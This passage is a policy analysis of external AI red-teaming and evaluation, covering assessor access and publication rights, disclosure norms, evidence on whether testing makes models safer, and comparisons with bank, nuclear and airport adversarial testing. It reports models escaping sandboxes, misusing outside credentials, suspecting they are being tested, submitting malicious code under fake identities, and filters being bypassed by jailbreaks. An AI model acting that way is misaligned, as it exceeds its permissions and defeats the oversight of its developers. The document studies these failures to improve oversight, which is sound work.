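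Apollo's team of six has four months. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager overruled a failed safety test, and nobody wrote this down. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complaining that the assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that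 assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The scope of the pilots is a bigger weakness than the missing Slack access. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, and that METR had asked to analyse internal incidents. There may be many such incidents. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records, but usually long after the company has made its release decisions.

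Employees may also be afraid to talk. Three safety researchers who worked closely on METR's report on the break-in recently lost their jobs at OpenAI, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders. All three say the new terms make it easy for the company to hide things. They have a grievance, but they also know better than most what an assessor might miss.

Even so, outsiders' rights to publish improved quickly during 2026. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the company's communications and legal team had to approve the post. During the monitoring review in July and August, METR and Redwood couldn't disclose redactions independently. In early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control, according to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, though OpenAI denied wanting approval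 over full reports. By mid-November, Apollo and Transluce had the right to tell readers when redactions affected their conclusions. These rights all come from contracts, and a company could offer worse terms next time.

### Time, money and security

Good access is of limited use if investigators lack the time to analyse what they find. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. The publisher's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

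Money can also weaken an outsider's position. Anthropic is paying Faculty, which the consultancy Accenture owns, to evaluate its models from inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. An evaluator with that much at stake has a reason to stay on good terms with its client. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, but a nonprofit that relies on donors can afford fewer investigations.

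Every outsider with sensitive access is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its accounts for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. These incidents support the companies' insistence on company-owned devices and on-site work, but they don't justify limits on which employees an assessor can meet.

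### Testers without a contract

Many people who find flaws have no agreement with the developer. Getting a chatbot to produce dangerous material usually breaks its terms of use, so the developer can close the tester's account. If the tester also bypasses a security control, the developer might sue or call the police.

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue or ban testers who follow certain rules, such as leaving other people's data alone and reporting flaws privately first. The promise binds only the company, not prosecutors. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main hacking law for good-faith security research, but that policy concerns security flaws. Whether it would help someone who tests if a chatbot gives harmful advice to depressed teenagers is less clear.

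Software companies have long received reports of flaws from outsiders through coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the company privately, the two agree on a deadline, often 90 days, and the finder publishes when the company has fixed the flaw or the time runs out. The deadline gives the finder some power over a company that would rather do nothing.

The method needs some changes for AI. An ordinary software bug usually affects one product, but the attacks in Gray Swan's competition often worked on several companies' models, so whoever finds one may have to warn every affected company. Many AI flaws also have no complete fix. If a developer has published a model's weights, it can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

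The main arrangements differ as follows.

| Arrangement | Access | Right to publish | Redaction | Power to delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to internal risk staff | Yes, with no company veto | Narrow categories; METR can object publicly | None announced |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models and records; pre-approved staff | Two reports, with limits on what employees say | Confidential information; Apollo can explain the effect | None announced |
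| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models and selected tests | Yes, except on internal-only models | Non-public information; Transluce can disclose the effect | None, but can go to the board's safety committee |
| Auditor under Illinois law, from 2028 | Unredacted documents | Developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy | By the developer | None |
| Outside tester using coordinated disclosure | The public product | Yes, usually after a fix or deadline | By agreement only | None |

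None of these outsiders can stop a launch. The EU's AI Office can keep a model off the market, but only if it learns of the finding.

### From a finding to a better rule

Documented cases of a red-team result changing the text of an AI standard, code of practice or company policy are hard to find. NIST's 2024 exercise could have been one, but the agency never published the report.

The closest cases concern risk reports and reference works. METR reviewed a pilot risk report that Anthropic published in 2025, and both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. In May 2026, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update another published risk report with changes the two had discussed. These exchanges reached the fifth step, the risk assessment. Singh and colleagues also mention ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that Microsoft, the research organisation MITRE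 and 11 others launched in 2020. Its editors draw on real attacks and red-team demonstrations, so findings do change a published document. But ATLAS describes attacks without requiring anyone to defend against them.

A regulator or standards body could build a similar process for its own rules. Developers, assessors and outside testers would send findings on a common form, and for each one, officials would ask whether a company could have the flaw while fully obeying the rule. If not, the company has broken the rule, and the finding is a matter for enforcement. If so, the rule has a gap, as with the split commands in the example, where the company's monitor did check every command.

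Every three months, officials would group the gaps by clause and publish a decision on each gap, with reasons for any they chose to leave. They could keep examples of attacks in an annex and update it without reopening the main text. If 20 developers each sent 50 findings a year and each finding took half a day to sort, the work would require two to three full-time staff.

Companies might look less hard for flaws, since each one they report could lead to a penalty or a stricter rule. The regulator could promise not to fine a company for a flaw that it reports promptly and fixes. Some companies would then escape punishment for careless work, but that seems worth accepting to learn about flaws that might otherwise remain secret.

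### How much to publish

Publishing a working attack helps defenders reproduce it, warns users, and lets other researchers check that it is real. It also helps criminals until developers fix the flaw. The balance depends on how many people already know the method, how many models it works on, and how soon a fix will arrive.

Companies have a further reason for secrecy. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that heavy redactions made METR's study harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would add to the risks METR was worried about. That concern is reasonable, but a company could use the same argument to withhold evidence that is merely embarrassing, and outsiders couldn't tell the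 difference. METR could, and in its review of the 2025 pilot report it judged the redactions justified on balance. A second reader who has seen the hidden material is probably the best available check.

For most attacks, the dispute over what to publish is about a few technical details. A tester can immediately publish that a flaw exists, what harm it could do, which version it affects, and whether anyone independent has confirmed the fix. The developer and the regulator need the exact prompts or code, but the public usually doesn't. For example, OpenAI's account of the ChatGPT Agent attack gives the success rate and the consequences without instructions for carrying it out.

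Nobody knows how to stop every prompt injection, so waiting for a complete fix before publishing an attack method would sometimes mean never publishing it. A publication deadline therefore makes sense for such flaws, and the developer should have to use the time before it to limit what a hijacked agent can do. If a method helps someone make a biological weapon, it is safer to keep the details private indefinitely and give the full record to a government body that can test whether the developer's safeguards still fail.

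## Do AI systems get safer when red-teaming guides decisions?

A developer can act on every finding its red team reports and still make nobody safer. Whether red-teaming works depends on four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. Testing finds faults.
2. Developers fix the faults that testers find.
3. The repaired system resists new attacks.
4. Fewer people come to harm.

The evidence that red-teaming finds faults is stronger than the evidence that it leads to lasting fixes or makes people safer. Suppose an AI product has 100 serious faults. Testers find 60, engineers fix 45, and 30 of those fixes hold against new attacks. The developer can truthfully report dozens of fixes, but the product still has 70 faults, and a criminal needs only one. People are safer only if the remaining faults are harder to find or do less damage, and you can't tell that from the number of fixes.

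### Finding faults and fixing them

Nobody seriously disputes that testing finds faults. AISI's experts and the participants in Gray Swan's hijacking competition broke every system they attacked.

It is harder to tell how many faults testers miss. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on a document Anthropic had just published, points to a gap in the company's classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers. The gap affected protection against chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic did not notice it for eleven months despite testing its models heavily.

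The evidence that developers fix the problems they find comes mostly from the developers themselves. OpenAI, for example, reported fixes to its monitoring system that have not been verified. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, in response to break-ins by its own models, Anthropic hardened its test environments and suspended many tests that gave models internet access.

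Anthropic also provides the clearest case of a safety concern delaying a release. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a reply to a critic by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Amodei says Anthropic had models of its powerful Mythos class in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only selected partners could use them, for defensive work. Amodei was defending the company's record, and thezvi thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several of the cases Amodei lists, but waiting four months to sell a leading model is expensive.

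Other decisions are harder to trace to a test result. Before releasing Mythos 5.2 in November, Anthropic had teams use it on difficult scientific tasks, some of them in biology. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 remained below its next threshold for biological risk. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees but complains that it's unclear what higher number would have crossed the threshold. Without that number, it's hard to tell whether any result would have changed the decision.

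None of these accounts gives a repair rate, such as the share of serious findings that a developer fixes within 90 days, with an outsider confirming the fix. Companies already keep most of the records needed to calculate one.

### How long a jailbreak takes

The best measurements of resistance to new attacks come from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). It compares how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests in two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. The first system took 10 minutes and the second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well once found.

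The first attack was quick because it used a vulnerability that was already public, whereas the second required a new method. Only the first attacker to find that method therefore needs the seven hours, though AISI expects a novice to need far longer than an expert. Once a method is public, how fast the developer patches it may matter as much as how long it took to find, and the 40-fold figure doesn't measure how fast developers patch.

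Red-teaming is only one possible cause of the improvement. AISI credits new methods of safety training, filters that monitor conversations as they happen, and more effort to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks. A comparison of two systems can't separate their effects.

Newer models may resist attacks better simply because they are more capable, but other evidence counts against this. AISI found almost no relationship between capability and robustness in data from a public attack competition. Capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

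Resistance also varies within a single model. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher, gives jailbreak times of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The model's general abilities are the same across topics, so the difference probably reflects how much work its developer put into each defence. It may also arise partly because, as AISI points out, topics with few legitimate uses are easier to block without inconveniencing honest users.

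These gains mostly don't extend to models whose weights anyone can download. Users can cheaply switch off such a model's filters and remove the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Davies estimates that these models are 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed models.

Filters can also fail against styles of attack that their developers didn't anticipate. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, cite research in which the performance of such defences varied drastically with the style of jailbreak. In another study they cite, tricks such as invisible characters got past some widely used filters up to 100 per cent of the time. They also warn that an attack success rate from one session may not be reproducible, so a small improvement after a fix could be due to chance.

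Attackers also improve, so a repair that works this year may fail next year. Mozilla has spent 2026 using successive Claude models to find and fix bugs in its Firefox browser. In Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says that each round left fewer and subtler bugs. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's bug-finding results. Firefox is ordinary software, but the same thing could happen with a language model's safeguards.

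Some developers pay bounties to outsiders who get round their safeguards. If nobody claims a bounty, the safeguards may be strong, or the reward may be too small to attract skilled people. A developer could learn more by offering the same reward for each new version and publishing how many hours people spent trying to claim it.

### The same model with and without a safeguard

AISI compared different systems. It is easier to see what a safeguard does when the model stays the same and only the safeguard changes.

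Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes Siren, a study in which Anthropic tested whether Claude models would leave their sandboxes. A sandbox is a closed environment where an AI agent works with limited files, tools and network access. The researchers built 26 of them and left an easy way out of each. They gave six Claude models routine maintenance tasks, some of them impossible to finish from inside. An agent could find useful material, such as login credentials, outside the sandbox. Some messages told the agent to look everywhere or stressed that the job was urgent, but none gave it permission to leave.

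The researchers then described the sandbox to the models and added six written rules. One required the agent to stop and alert someone if a task needed access it hadn't been given. With these instructions, the models left the sandbox 68 to 96 per cent less often. The newest models left in at most about 2 per cent of scenarios, but the older Mythos 5 still left in nearly a quarter. In a separate test, a tool for reporting the flaw to the sandbox's operators lowered the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points.

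This is good evidence that the instructions changed the models' behaviour. It is weaker evidence about new attacks, because the scenarios apparently involved no adversary trying to defeat the six rules. Someone hijacking an agent would try to defeat them, for instance by planting a false message that the rules no longer applied.

### From 39 per cent to 3.1 per cent

Anthropic also reported a large improvement between models in a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping the sandbox. Siren, which counted only misuse that no reasonable reading of the task would allow, shows a similar fall.

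| Model | Used outside credentials or files | Clear misuse in Siren | Mentioned a possible test in Siren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% | 29–36% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% | 29–36% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.6–1.6% | 67% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% | 43–67% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% | 43–67% |

Anthropic's researchers have trouble explaining the fall in Siren. They know that Mythos 5.2 used outside resources less and less during reinforcement learning, but they don't know whether the newer models' caution comes from training or from suspecting that they are being tested.

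The suspicion that models express can't explain most of the fall on its own. The least favourable figures for the newer models are misuse in 1.6 per cent of scenarios and suspicion in 67 per cent. If suspicious models never misbehave, all the misuse happened in the other 33 per cent of scenarios, at a rate of about 5 per cent, which is still far below Mythos 5's 25.8 per cent. This reasoning fails if models are most suspicious in the scenarios most likely to elicit misuse, or if they often suspect a test without mentioning it, as Opus 4.6 did in AISI's tests.

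Even if the improvement is real, it may not carry over to ordinary use. Anthropic wrote in the November post that Ryan describes that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that "it scored better on a set of evals someone built".

Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the model's responses, compared with 21 per cent of scenarios in the sandbox test. These figures don't conflict, because the first is a share of responses during ordinary work and the second is a share of scenarios designed to elicit such actions. Even a rate of 0.01 per cent would mean 10,000 unwanted actions in 100 million responses. A model that misbehaves less often per task can therefore do more harm in total if people give it more tasks and wider access.

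Each escape could also become more damaging. Mythos 5.2 is very capable at hacking, and in another of Anthropic's tests it rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security. The rate of sandbox misuse fell almost 13-fold between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, but if the average incident became 13 times as harmful, the expected harm would be about the same.

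At least one real event fits the ranking in the table. Mythos 5, which scored worst, attacked real people during AISI's hacking evaluation in July. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. This is a reason to take the test seriously, but we can't tell from one event how much safer the newer models are.

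### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers also combine test results into a single judgement of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this for the danger that its models could cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company didn't intend. Its argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act undetected, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to exist without the company knowing, and that the threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic rated the overall risk as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

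In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

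If METR is right, the low risk is little evidence of whether red-teaming and safeguards work, because a weak model would have been fairly safe without them. The low risk is also reassuring only for a short time, because capabilities keep improving. Anthropic released the stronger Mythos 5.2 within a month of the review.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal version of the risk report, so they could judge Anthropic's argument but not check the evidence behind it. Anthropic could also veto publication, though it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review.

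Anthropic's risk report does list several of these weaknesses, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that their capabilities might change suddenly as they get larger. But earlier in the year, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had similarly found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low. In November, METR agreed that this risk had been low for the July models.

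### Why harm is the hardest thing to measure

No published work seems to compare harm between developers, or between jurisdictions, with and without a duty to red-team. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it assesses the risk from AI agents inside those companies and doesn't make this comparison.

Comparing developers that test their models with developers that don't would be hard to do well, because the leading developers all test in some way. Those that test most also tend to have the most capable models and many users, so they might have more incidents even if the testing helps.

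Comparing Europe with the United States wouldn't solve this. Developers sell largely the same models in both places, so testing done to satisfy EU law also protects Americans, and the two regions could suffer the same harm per user even if the law worked. A researcher could compare developers just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53, but there are probably too few frontier developers near it.

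Incident counts are also incomplete, even when a company has all the records and searches them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 test transcripts, which found the three break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic found it in August while preparing files for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

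A company that searches hard for incidents will look more dangerous than one that doesn't search. The number of incidents can also fall for reasons unrelated to the model's behavior. For example, when Anthropic suspended many tests with internet access, it removed opportunities for a model to break into anything during those tests.

Counts of blocked requests have a similar problem. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than its predecessor in early testing. If the safeguards are just as robust, as Anthropic says, the new filters stop fewer innocent users. But the number of blocks could also fall because the filters miss more attacks. Someone would have to check a sample of the requests that got through to tell the difference.

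Blocking a request, even correctly, may not prevent any harm. In reply to a critic, Amodei says Anthropic has seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. Some of the people behind those attempts might have failed anyway, and others might have moved to a model with weaker safeguards.

Rising capabilities also make it harder to compare harm over time. Suppose criminals use a model to cause $100 million of harm in a year. The next model is more capable and would allow $200 million of harm, but better safeguards prevent half of it. Harm stays at $100 million, so a before-and-after comparison would suggest that the safeguards did nothing. If capabilities had stayed flat, the same safeguards would have cut harm to $50 million.

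The main benefit of safeguards may be delay. AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable models can create an "adaptation buffer", which is time for defenders to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. Amodei says that many companies secured their systems while Anthropic was holding back its Mythos models. If so, some of the benefit went to companies that may never use Claude, and figures on the misuse of Claude wouldn't include it.

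### A study that could measure the effect

A randomised trial could deal with most of these problems. There are too few frontier developers to randomise, but thousands of companies build products on their models. Suppose a regulator recruits 400 companies that are about to launch customer assistants like the bank's, all built on the same model so that capability doesn't differ between groups.

A random half would get a written threat model and a red-team exercise before launch, and would have to fix any serious problems found or delay the launch. The other half would follow their usual practice and get the same help a year later. This seems ethically acceptable because nobody would be less protected than without the trial.

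The regulator would measure each of the four claims separately:

- *Finding:* how many serious faults the red teams discover before launch.
- *Fixing:* what share of them the companies repair within 90 days, as confirmed by someone outside the company.
- *Resistance:* how many hours new testers, who haven't seen the earlier reports, need to break each company's assistant.
- *Harm:* how many companies suffer a confirmed data leak or fraudulent payment through the assistant during the first year.

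Both groups would need the same logging, or the red-teamed companies might report more incidents simply because they had learned where to look. The people who confirm incidents shouldn't know which group a company is in. If the new testers found something dangerous, they would have to tell the company at once. Their tests should therefore come at the end of the year, so that these warnings don't help the comparison group too early.

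The number of companies needed for a trial depends on how common the harm is. If 20 per cent of ordinary companies had a confirmed incident and red-teaming halved that to 10 per cent, a trial with about 200 companies in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the rates were 2 and 1 per cent, each group would need about 2,300 companies. At $30,000 per exercise, red-teaming all 400 companies in the smaller trial would cost $12 million, less than 1 per cent of what Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest in embedded evaluation.

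Frontier developers could run a cheaper test of whether their repairs resist new attacks. Suppose a red team has 60 working attacks on an unreleased model. An outsider picks 20 at random and withholds them from the engineers, who repair the model using the other 40. If the repaired model stops 38 of those 40 but only 6 of the 20 withheld attacks, the engineers have mostly blocked particular examples. If it stops 18 of the 20, they have fixed a more general weakness. The engineers would get the withheld attacks before release, so the test wouldn't leave users exposed.

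Developers could also apply a new anti-fraud filter to a random half of accounts a month early and compare confirmed fraud in the two halves. They shouldn't do this with safeguards against biological weapons, because delaying those by a month for half the users could be seriously dangerous.

None of these studies could measure how many catastrophes red-teaming prevented. A customer assistant that leaks bank balances is also a poor stand-in for a model that escapes its developer's control, so good results from the trial would be much stronger evidence for requiring red-teaming against fraud and data leaks than against loss of control.

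## What has mandatory adversarial testing achieved in other sectors?

Nobody has run such a trial for AI, but governments have been arranging mock attacks on banks, nuclear power plants and airports for more than a decade. US nuclear plants have become much better at repelling them. Airport checkpoints failed most of the covert tests whose results leaked, and British bank regulators publish too little for outsiders to tell whether the banks have improved.

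### How British regulators attack banks

Threat-led penetration testing is an authorised attack on an organisation's live systems that copies the methods of the attackers it is most likely to face. UK financial regulators have used it since 2014 in a scheme called CBEST. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a guide for participants, divides each test into four phases:

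1. *Initiation.* The regulator asks a bank, insurer or other important firm to take part. The firm identifies its most important services and hires two accredited outside companies.
2. *Threat intelligence.* One company works out who might plausibly attack the firm and what they could learn about it, then writes attack scenarios.
3. *Penetration testing.* The other company carries out the scenarios on the firm's live systems. It also assesses how well the firm detects and responds to the attack.
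4. *Closure.* The firm finalises a plan to fix the weaknesses, and the regulator supervises the work.

Only a small group of senior staff knows about the test, so the firm's defenders have to treat the attack as real. If the secret gets out, the group must tell the regulator immediately. The regulator normally receives the results unredacted, and later publishes the common findings from all the firms it tested.

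Testers could combine the weaknesses that the Bank of England (2025) reported into a single attack. For example, they find an employee's name and job on social media, phone the helpdesk posing as that person, and get a new password. They log in and find an administrator's password in a spreadsheet on a shared drive. The network has few internal barriers, so they can use that password to reach the payment system. The monitoring software is badly tuned and doesn't raise the alarm.

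### The same weaknesses every year

Testers used 469 successful tactics in the 13 assessments covered by the 2025 findings, or about 36 per assessment. The regulators didn't publish how many tactics failed or how often the testers reached their final target, so the number is weak evidence of how secure the firms were. The regulators first mapped tactics this way in 2025, so there is no earlier count for comparison.

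The Bank of England's findings for 2023 and 2024 describe the common weaknesses but contain no such counts.

| Area | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Too few checks on passwords; credentials left in easily accessible places | Weak passwords, some stored in plain text | As in 2024 |
| Patching and configuration | Insecure configuration | Inconsistent configuration; unpatched systems | As in 2024 |
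| Access control | Excessive privileges; critical servers without strong login checks | Excessive privileges; critical systems without strong login checks | Excessive privileges |
| Networks | Too little separation | Too little separation | Too little separation |
| Detection | Missing logs; too few specialists | Poorly tuned monitoring; failure to contain testers after detecting them | Poorly tuned monitoring |

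CBEST could be improving security even if its annual reports keep finding the same weaknesses, because the regulators test different firms each year. Suppose 60 out of 100 firms have weak passwords, and the regulators test 13 firms a year, all of which then fix their passwords for good. Each group of 13 would include about eight firms with weak passwords, so the annual report would barely change, but after three years the number of firms with weak passwords would have fallen from 60 to about 37.

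The attacks change each year, and testers look for an easy way in, so the results will tend to include basic weaknesses even if these are becoming rarer.

The recurring findings are better evidence of how much publishing them helps. The regulators want untested firms to read the reports and fix the same weaknesses. By 2025 their warnings about passwords had been public for at least two years, and some of the country's most important financial firms still hadn't acted on them.

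There are a few encouraging signs. In 2023 the regulators found that firms with mature security were more likely to disrupt even the most sophisticated attackers. Firms' scores for their threat-intelligence operations were among their lowest in 2023 and 2024 but their highest in 2025, although the firms scored themselves.

The regulators warn that quick fixes often leave the underlying problem in place. For example, a firm might change a password found in a spreadsheet without asking why staff keep passwords in spreadsheets. The regulators therefore encourage firms to check that each repair works and reduces risk. They also want firms to use different testing companies from one CBEST assessment to the next, and will question those that don't.

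Comparing countries doesn't settle whether the scheme works. US regulators mostly encourage tabletop exercises rather than attacks on live systems. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* notes that it is hard to tell which country's banks are more secure, because the UK doesn't publish results for individual banks and the US has no equivalent tests. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* that measures of what works in cybersecurity are "very, very hard to come by".

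For firms that have been through two CBEST tests, the regulators could probably use their own files to publish the share of serious weaknesses from the first test that were still there in the second.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes similar testing a legal duty. Financial firms selected by authorities must generally undergo a threat-led test at least every three years. The largest banks must use outside testers, while other firms may use their own staff but must use outside testers for every third test. The first three years end in January 2028, so it is too early to compare results over time.

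### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes a threat model for nuclear plants, called the "design-basis threat", and stages mock attacks based on it. The model describes the attackers' characteristics, equipment and tactics, and every plant must be able to defend against them.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how the exercises worked in 2025. Every three years, inspectors study a plant's defences, rehearse attacks on a mock-up, and design scenarios with help from active-duty special forces. A mock adversary force then tries to reach enough safety equipment to damage the reactor's core or spent fuel. The exercise uses simulated weapons and explosives, and a separate group of guards protects the plant while it runs.

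The exercises began in 1991 and were much easier for the defenders in the first decade. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003), a review by Congress's auditors, found that plants got up to 12 months' notice and often used the time to train their guards or add barriers. The defenders still often lost, although the attackers were often off-duty guards or managers with no training in offensive tactics and usually carried rubber guns.

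| Period | Defences | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2001 | As in the plant's security plan | 19 of 35 plants (54%) |
| 1991–2001 | Strengthened for the exercise | 10 of 45 plants (22%) |
| 2014 | No strengthening allowed | 1 of 23 exercises (4%) |
| 2025 | No strengthening allowed | 2 of 33 exercises (6%) |

The 54 per cent figure may be too low. An NRC official told the auditors that 52 of the first 55 evaluations had used more guards than the security plan provided for, so some of the plants in the first row had probably added guards as well. The official in charge of the programme also said the NRC had held back some of the attackers' capabilities. With those capabilities, too many plants would have failed, and the programme might have been abolished.

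That fear was reasonable. Lyman writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* (2026) that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 had failed, and that the embarrassed industry got the NRC to cancel the programme that summer. The NRC restored it after staff leaked their objections to the press. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists and has campaigned for stricter nuclear security for decades.

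In November 2000, the NRC stopped letting plants strengthen their defences for the exercises. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, it ordered plants to improve their guard forces and barriers, and in 2003 it toughened the design-basis threat. Congress made the three-yearly exercises a legal requirement in 2005.

The figure for 2014 comes from POWER, a trade magazine. The NRC recorded between zero and two ineffective exercises in every year from 2018 to 2025. The older figures count plants that failed at least one exercise, whereas the newer ones count ineffective exercises. But even if the two failures in 2025 happened at different sites, only 11 per cent of the 18 sites failed. Lyman, who thinks the NRC is far too lenient, agrees that plants have become significantly better at defending themselves.

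It's unclear how much of the improvement is due to the exercises, because the NRC also directly ordered plants to strengthen their security. The early results suggest that the exercises could have helped by leading some plants to improve their defences beforehand. Plants that prepared for an exercise failed less than half as often as those that didn't. But plants that added guards for an exercise could send them home afterwards. The US Department of Energy avoids this problem at its own nuclear sites by requiring them to keep any improvement they make for an exercise.

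Failing an exercise also has mild consequences. The NRC rated the resulting findings from 2018 to 2025 as having "very low" security significance, which means it takes no further action once the plant has fixed the fault. The details are secret, so outsiders can't judge whether those ratings were right.

In April 2026, the NRC voted to cut back its security inspections. Its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says the new approach draws on 25 years of experience and needs about half the resources. Plants will have more say in designing the mock attacks, though the NRC will still review and approve the scenarios. After 2028, the NRC plans only to observe one exercise that each plant runs itself.

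Lyman objects that plants could design these exercises so that the defenders win. A single exercise would also be less likely to expose a weakness than the two in each current inspection. If a plant's guards would lose to one attack in ten, one exercise has a 10 per cent chance of exposing that weakness, compared with 19 per cent for two independent exercises.

### Covert tests at airports

Undercover testers regularly try to get guns and fake bombs past the screeners of the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The government classifies the results, so the public knows only the failure rates that have leaked:

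- In 2007, screeners missed 75 per cent of the dangerous items, according to a newspaper report cited at a 2015 hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives.
- In 2015, they missed 67 of 70, or 96 per cent, according to an ABC News report described by Inserra (2015), in *TSA Failures Point to Need for Private Airport Security*.
- In 2017, the failure rate was "in the ballpark" of 80 per cent, a source told Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*.

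These figures don't show a trend, because the tests may have differed in the items hidden and the airports visited. The figures may also exaggerate the danger from real terrorists. According to ABC News, John Pistole, then head of the TSA, in 2013 called the agency's own red team "super terrorists" who knew exactly what its procedures were.

Roth, then inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the TSA, didn't accept this kind of excuse for the 2015 results. Those tests took place in realistic conditions, and he told Congress that technology, procedures and people had all failed, with consistent results across every airport. The TSA responded faster than it had after earlier tests. Roth (2016) reported that it had begun making changes well before the audit was final and had set up a special team to analyse the failures. But the inspector general's office still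 found weaknesses in all three areas in the next round of tests, in 2017 (DHS OIG, 2017).

Spending money didn't reliably fix the problem either. The TSA told DHS OIG (2019) that after a 2009 audit it had spent $540 million on equipment for screening checked bags and $11 million on training. When the inspectors tested baggage screening again in 2014, they found no improvement.

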